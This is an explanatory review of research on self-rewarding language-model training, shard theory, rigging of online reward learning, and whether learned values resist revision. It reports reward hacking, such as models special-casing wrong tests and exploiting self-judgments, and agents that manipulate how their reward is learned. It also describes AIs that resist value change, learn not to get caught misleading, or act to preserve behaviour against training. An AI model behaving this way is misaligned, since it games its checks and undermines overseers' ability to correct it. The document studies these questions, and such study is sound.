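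How well a model can judge itself depends partly on how easy the answers are to check. He and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Solutions can be hard to find, but checking them takes only simple arithmetic. When the model judged its own solutions, the accuracy of its verdicts fell around step 200 as it learned to exploit them, then recovered. Its true score kept rising, and it did much better than when it was rewarded for confidence. But the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two ways of asking for the verdict, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both.

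He and colleagues class a model's checks of its own answers as an external reward because they rely on checking being easier than solving. But the model still produces the verdict, so its mistakes can enter the reward. A program that runs code or checks a formal proof gives a more reliable reward because training can't change its verdicts, although a model may still find gaps in what the program tests.

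### Why wrong votes can still teach something

A language model that rewards its own answers can become more accurate early in training, as well as more consistent. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite a model whose majority answers on a standard mathematics test went from 66.4% to 85.2% correct after training on its own votes. If training only reinforced each question's most common answer, those majority answers would not become more accurate.

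They explain this by noting that each update adds up the changes computed from every question in a batch. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong vote therefore has little effect unless other wrong votes change the model in the same direction.

Random labeling errors mostly cancel out. Flipping 30% of the true labels at random shrinks the average update to 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 40% of its original size but doesn't change its direction. When the same share of labels was flipped by a rule that marked the longest right answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right, the update lost its original direction.

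Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote errors behaved more like random errors. On five models, updates from majority votes pointed in the same direction as updates from true answers, within measurement error. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made right answers more likely, to a first approximation, on 82% of them.

This also suggests why He and colleagues' model improved after training on 32 mostly wrong votes. It is consistent with the collapse results, because a growing bias towards "1" is a shared error that doesn't cancel. Wilson and colleagues report how far the errors aligned at the start and after 10 and 20 steps, whereas He and colleagues' most stable runs, on a smaller model, collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In Wilson and colleagues' runs, training on true answers still led to better final accuracy than training on majority votes.

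### What the guarantees guarantee

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a stronger defence, proving that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor start. In the paper's theory, the reward for a response is the logarithm of the model's probability of giving it. In the ideal case with a penalty weight of 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. An answer that starts at 60% rises to 69%, 84% and 96% over three rounds.

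Their theorem limits how often the final model is unsure of its own top response. After T rounds with n examples each, the share of questions on which that response has a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most roughly

(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T − 1)/2)]

The number κ₀ is the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the starting model assigns to the top response. If p is always 1%, κ₀ is 100. The second term in the brackets shrinks with every round, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the influence of a poor start decays exponentially.

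The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The model must be able to represent the ideal result of an update, and training must find the best fit to the data in each round.
- On every question and in every round, the top response must have a probability of at least c.
- The logarithm of that probability must exceed the logarithm for the next-best response by at least γ.

The second assumption is hard to meet for long answers. If each of 100 words has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003. The limit is then not very informative unless each round has far more than 37,000 examples.

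It also weakens the claim about a poor start. The minimum c includes the first round, so κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets therefore starts no larger than the first, and extra rounds can at most halve the limit. A model with a very poor start has a large κ₀, but its c must then be small, which keeps the first term large however long training continues.

More importantly, the theorem's guarantee doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. If the right answer starts at 40% and its only rival at 60%, the same ideal rounds reduce it to 31%, 16% and 4%, and the model meets the guarantee by becoming sure of the wrong answer. The theorem also doesn't require the top response to stay the same from round to round. A model that answered "1" to every question with near certainty would satisfy the guarantee almost perfectly.

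## Can learned values influence the training that would revise them?

An agent's learned values can influence the training that would revise them, because they affect its actions, and its actions affect the experience it learns from. How long those values last depends mainly on the training rule and on how much reward the agent loses by acting on them.

### How a tendency could strengthen itself

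Alex Turner, Quintin Pope, David Udell and other alignment researchers developed shard theory, an account of how rewards produce values. One of its standard examples is a baby who discovers lollipops:

1. The baby moves at random and happens to get a lollipop into its mouth.
2. The sugar triggers a reward, and the brain strengthens whatever was active just before, such as reaching for a bright red disc.
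3. The next time the baby sees a red disc, it is more likely to reach for it.
4. Reaching brings more sugar, which strengthens reaching again. If crying brings lollipops closer, crying gets stronger too.

In shard theory, a shard is a tendency that becomes active in certain situations and steers behaviour in ways that led to reward before. On this theory, adult values are large collections of shards.

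Adults can also foresee how rewards would change them. A student who dislikes their own selfish streak might turn down the most prestigious law school because they expect years of reward for selfish behaviour to make the streak worse. The student's other values thus lead them to avoid training that would weaken those values.

### Does a head start grow?

Suppose a tidying robot goes to the kitchen 60% of the time and to the workshop 40% of the time. The kitchen gives a reward of 1 and the workshop gives 1.2. The probability that the robot chooses the kitchen is the logistic function of the kitchen's strength minus the workshop's strength.

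Under the simplest rule, the tendency behind each choice is strengthened by half the reward. The tendency to choose the kitchen gains 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30 per choice on average, and the tendency to choose the workshop gains 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.24, so the kitchen's lead grows even though its reward is smaller. This happens whenever the odds of choosing the kitchen, here 1.5, are higher than the ratio of the workshop's reward to the kitchen's, here 1.2. Near the balance point, where the kitchen is chosen about 55% of the time, each choice multiplies the distance from balance by about 1.27, as in a feedback loop with a gain above 1.

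Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, instead scale each update by the chance that the agent would have chosen something else. A visit to the kitchen raises its lead by 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.20, and a visit to the workshop lowers it by 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.36. Since the workshop gets 40% of the visits, the average change is 0.120 − 0.144 = −0.024. The table shows the kitchen's share of choices if every update equals the average change at that point.

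| Choices | Simple rule, starting at 60% | Simple rule, starting at 40% | Policy gradient, starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 71% | 16% | 57% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 54% |
| 20 | Over 99% | Under 1% | 48% |
| 100 | Over 99% | Under 1% | 16% |

Shard theory's self-strengthening loop therefore appears under the simple rule but not, on average, under the policy gradient. A strong initial preference for the kitchen still slows correction. If the robot starts by choosing the kitchen 60% of the time, the kitchen loses its lead after about 16 choices. If it starts at 99%, this takes about 1,080 choices because the robot rarely visits the workshop. If both rooms gave the same reward, any initial share would stay the same on average, as the student's beliefs do without an answer key.

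### Moving towards what the learner already rates highly

Actor-critic training gives the learner's own values a more direct role. It strengthens an action when the TD error is positive, which can happen without any reward. If the robot rates the corridor at 5 and the workshop at 8, and γ is 0.9, then an unrewarded walk from the corridor to the workshop produces an error of 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. Training makes that walk more likely because of estimates the robot already held. Some shard theorists think this reinforcement of moves towards higher-rated states explains more about what agents come to value than reward does.

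If the workshop is really worth only 2, the robot's visits will lower its estimate of the workshop's value. Once the estimate falls below about 5.6, the same walk produces a negative error, and training starts to discourage the walk. This correction depends on the robot having no control over the workshop's reward.

### Reward as a cause of values

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training with rewards does not usually produce an agent whose main goal is reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot learns that the button causes the reward. If the robot pressed the button itself, the reward would train it to press buttons instead of clearing rubbish, so a robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason not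 to press it.

One counterargument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should select agents that want reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is always the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward, so we can't tell from the score which one training has produced.

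In 2023 Turner restricted the claim to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. Some other programs search for the actions with the highest predicted value, which brings them closer to pursuing reward deliberately. Turner also withdrew an earlier statement that policy gradients always strengthen the computations that came before a reward, and now says that they make certain actions more likely in certain situations. In the essay, Turner accepts that people care about reward to some extent, since most would probably rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than eat pizza and feel no pleasure.

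### An agent that can influence its own reward function

The robot's reward function was fixed, but some agents have to learn theirs, for example by asking people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses an agent that learns its reward function while acting on it.

Let h be the agent's complete history of actions and observations, and π its policy. A learning process gives each possible reward function R a probability, P(R | h), that depends on this history. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

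Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

The history appears twice after P(h | π) because it determines both which reward function applies and how well the agent scores on it. An agent can therefore raise its score by steering towards an easier reward function.

A learning process is *riggable* if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with depends on its policy. It is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, and the history merely provides evidence about them:

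P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

An uninfluenceable process has an external anchor, because nothing the agent does can change which reward function is correct.

In the paper's main example, a child will adopt whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. Becoming a banker earns 10 and becoming a doctor earns 1. The type of learning process depends on what the child knows about the parents:

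| What the child believes | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

In the middle row, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so choosing whom to ask doesn't change the average. But that choice does decide the career whenever the parents disagree.

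Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A weaker converse also holds. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average rewards, and so the same best policy. This counterpart can look strange. For the middle row, its reward function is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's if both parents would say banker, and half of each if they disagree. The two functions average to the banker's reward alone, which the child should adopt after hearing only that the mother says banker.

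An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can flip a switch so that it is rewarded if the other colour wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, but the agent should flip the switch because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

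Another theorem is that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to accept a certain loss of reward, whichever function turned out to apply. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both careers. The child in the bottom row still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 from asking the father. Yet whether the child became a banker or a doctor, they would prefer to have avoided the penalty.

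### Agents that avoid asking

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas with a simple Q-learner on a 4-by-3 grid. The agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step cost 0.1. If it asked neither parent, its reward function was an equal mixture of the banker's and the doctor's. The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct.

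| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Reward by its own measure | Correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both doctor | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All combinations equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer, and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 |

In the first two cases, the agent already knew what both parents would say, but it still wasted steps asking when it wanted the answer and avoided asking when it didn't.

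The paper's remedy is to define the correct reward by what would have happened without the agent's interference. An agent told to maximise "whatever someone writes in this envelope in an hour" can write its own instructions. If it must instead maximise what someone would have written had it never been switched on, writing in the envelope achieves nothing. On the grid, an agent with this kind of rule learned what the mother would have said on a fixed default walk. It got 9.9, 0.9 and 5.0 in the three cases. But designers must specify a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process which people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so keeping the ability to correct the agent later also gives the agent a way to manipulate the process.

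This agent judges a plan by the reward function it will have afterwards, so it welcomes a change to one that is easier to satisfy. The rubbish robot, by contrast, judges plans by its present values and resists a change that would replace them. Both interfere with training, but in opposite directions, so researchers need to know which standard an agent uses before they can predict its behaviour.

### Too much updating or too little

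Byrnes, who proposed the long-term predictor, sees a dilemma for designers of brain-like AI. If training keeps updating an agent's motivations, they will increasingly match the reward function, including its mistakes. For example, if human approval counts as reward, a capable agent might threaten people until they approve. But if the updates stop, the agent keeps its existing motivations, which may be wrong in other ways.

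He discusses several ways to limit the updates:

- Developers could find a concept such as "human flourishing" inside the agent, make it a strong desire, and prevent any other desire from outgrowing it.
- The agent could avoid experiences that would change it, as people avoid cigarettes because they don't want to become addicted. A capable program might also edit its own learning rates.
- The design could allow some updates only in certain situations. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when they are present and stops updating this skill when they are absent, so that time alone doesn't teach people to stop caring about their friends.

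Ending all updates early might not work, because an agent can learn a bad lesson before a good one. When people catch an AI misleading them, their annoyance teaches it not to get caught. Byrnes expects an agent to learn this before it learns not to mislead.

An agent that blocks its own updates might preserve good motivations or bad ones. Byrnes expects agents with long-term goals to resist change by default. For example, someone who has spent years working for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. But he does not think resistance is inevitable, because people often welcome changes in what they want and see them as growing wiser.

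Limiting updates has drawbacks. The result depends on which desires the agent happens to learn first, and even a frozen desire can change in effect because its meaning depends on the agent's other concepts. An agent that wants people to flourish may face a case that fits only part of that idea, such as whether to talk an unhappy religious believer out of their faith. A person would think it over and consult their own feelings, but an agent without human social instincts lacks those feelings, and Byrnes expects it to make some blatant mistakes.

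Some of Byrnes's readers disagree, because current language models already make sensible moral judgements about strange scenarios. He answers that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so those scenarios aren't truly new to the models. That answer is hard to test, since any scenario that people can describe and judge today may resemble something in the training data. Byrnes has become less confident about one part of the argument. In July 2026 he wrote that limited updating is not central to explaining why people are kind.

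### Training on honest answers can increase cheating

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tested whether a model learns from the reasoning behind a correct answer as well as from the answer. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems that each had several test cases, one of them wrong. The model could pass every test only by cheating, which meant writing code that treated one input as a special case.

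The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten attempts per problem and kept only honest solutions, using another language model as judge and checking many by hand. This left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples in one of two ways:

- One version kept the instruction that encouraged cheating. The model learned to give honest answers despite the instruction, and cheated less afterwards.
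- The other version removed the instruction but kept the reasoning and answers that the model had produced under it. On new problems of the same kind, this model cheated significantly more than it had before training.

The likely cause is the reasoning in the examples. Half of the examples referred to the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% included a remark that a test was wrong. One included reasoning about adding a special case for the wrong test, but the final code was the correct function. Training rewarded this reasoning along with the honest answer.

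Hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up from its own writing could explain part of the effect, but not all of it. When the researchers trained other models on the same examples, removing the instruction led every model to cheat more than keeping it did. Compared with before training, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated often to begin with, cheated less.

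Azarbal and colleagues also report that training on honest examples with the instruction to cheat removed led to nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on examples that all contained cheating. One reader objected that this comparison is misleading because the ordinary training kept the instruction, so the model could have learned to cheat only when told to.

The experiment supports one step in shard theory, that training can strengthen the thinking that leads to a rewarded answer. It doesn't test the rest of the loop, in which the model would steer its own training, because the researchers chose the examples and an instruction supplied the thoughts about cheating. The reasoning was also part of the text the model learned to reproduce, so training may have strengthened only the written reasoning and not the internal computations behind it. Several readers asked for a test that trains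 on the answers alone, which would help separate the two. The main experiment covered only one kind of coding task, and the researchers don't think this mechanism explains why leading models cheat today.

In later work, Azarbal and others reversed the method. They generated answers under instructions that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model to give those answers under more permissive instructions.

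### Is this different from goal misgeneralisation?

Some alignment researchers replied that the idea was not new. Work on goal misgeneralisation had already described agents that earn high reward in training for the wrong reasons and then behave badly elsewhere. For example, an agent that learns to seek red objects in a maze goes wrong once the goal is no longer red. Earlier experiments had also produced bad behaviour from perfectly labelled data.

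Defenders of the experiment say it differs from the maze case because the maze agent's wrong goal earned it reward, whereas cheating earned the coding model nothing, since the researchers had removed every example of it. The researchers also drew the training and test problems from the same source. But in the discussion of the experiment, one reader pointed out that removing the cheating answers itself made training differ from testing. The coding result is therefore narrower than its defenders first suggested, though it does show that checking every final answer isn't always enough.

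### Would more exploration or more training remove the effect?

Turner argues that no capable agent in the real world explores by trying every action, because one that did would soon destroy itself. If an agent did keep exploring this way, its early preferences should stop mattering, as they do in Q-learning with a table. A person who learned this way would end up travelling across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

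This reply is stronger for agents that choose their own experiences than for language models in a laboratory, because developers decide which problems a language model sees and can force it to sample unusual answers. Early in training, an agent may also come across a harmful reward before it has values that would make it avoid one. Turner accepts this and recommends keeping the reward button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

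However, exploration doesn't always weaken existing values. *PeliGrietzer's Shortform* gives the example of someone who takes ketamine before studying mathematics. The drug is rewarding, which strengthens the habit of taking it. But the person also learns what it does to their studying, and because they care about mathematics, they decide not to do it again and end up less inclined to take the drug before studying, despite the reward.

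A further objection is that training will remove values that fit the reward poorly. *Value drift threat models* argues that an agent's values, taken together, must be ones that would once have scored well on its training measure. One value that matches human interests, among a thousand others, is therefore not enough to make the agent safe. The tidying robot is a small example of the same pressure. Under the policy gradient, its preference for the lower-reward kitchen fell from 60% to 16% in 100 choices.

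Training pushes a learned value to change only if that value lowers the agent's reward. An agent that understood its training could behave as the reward required, whatever its real preferences were. Those preferences would then have no effect on its score, and training would not push them to change. Researchers have found that some language models act to preserve their existing behaviour when they believe that training would change it.
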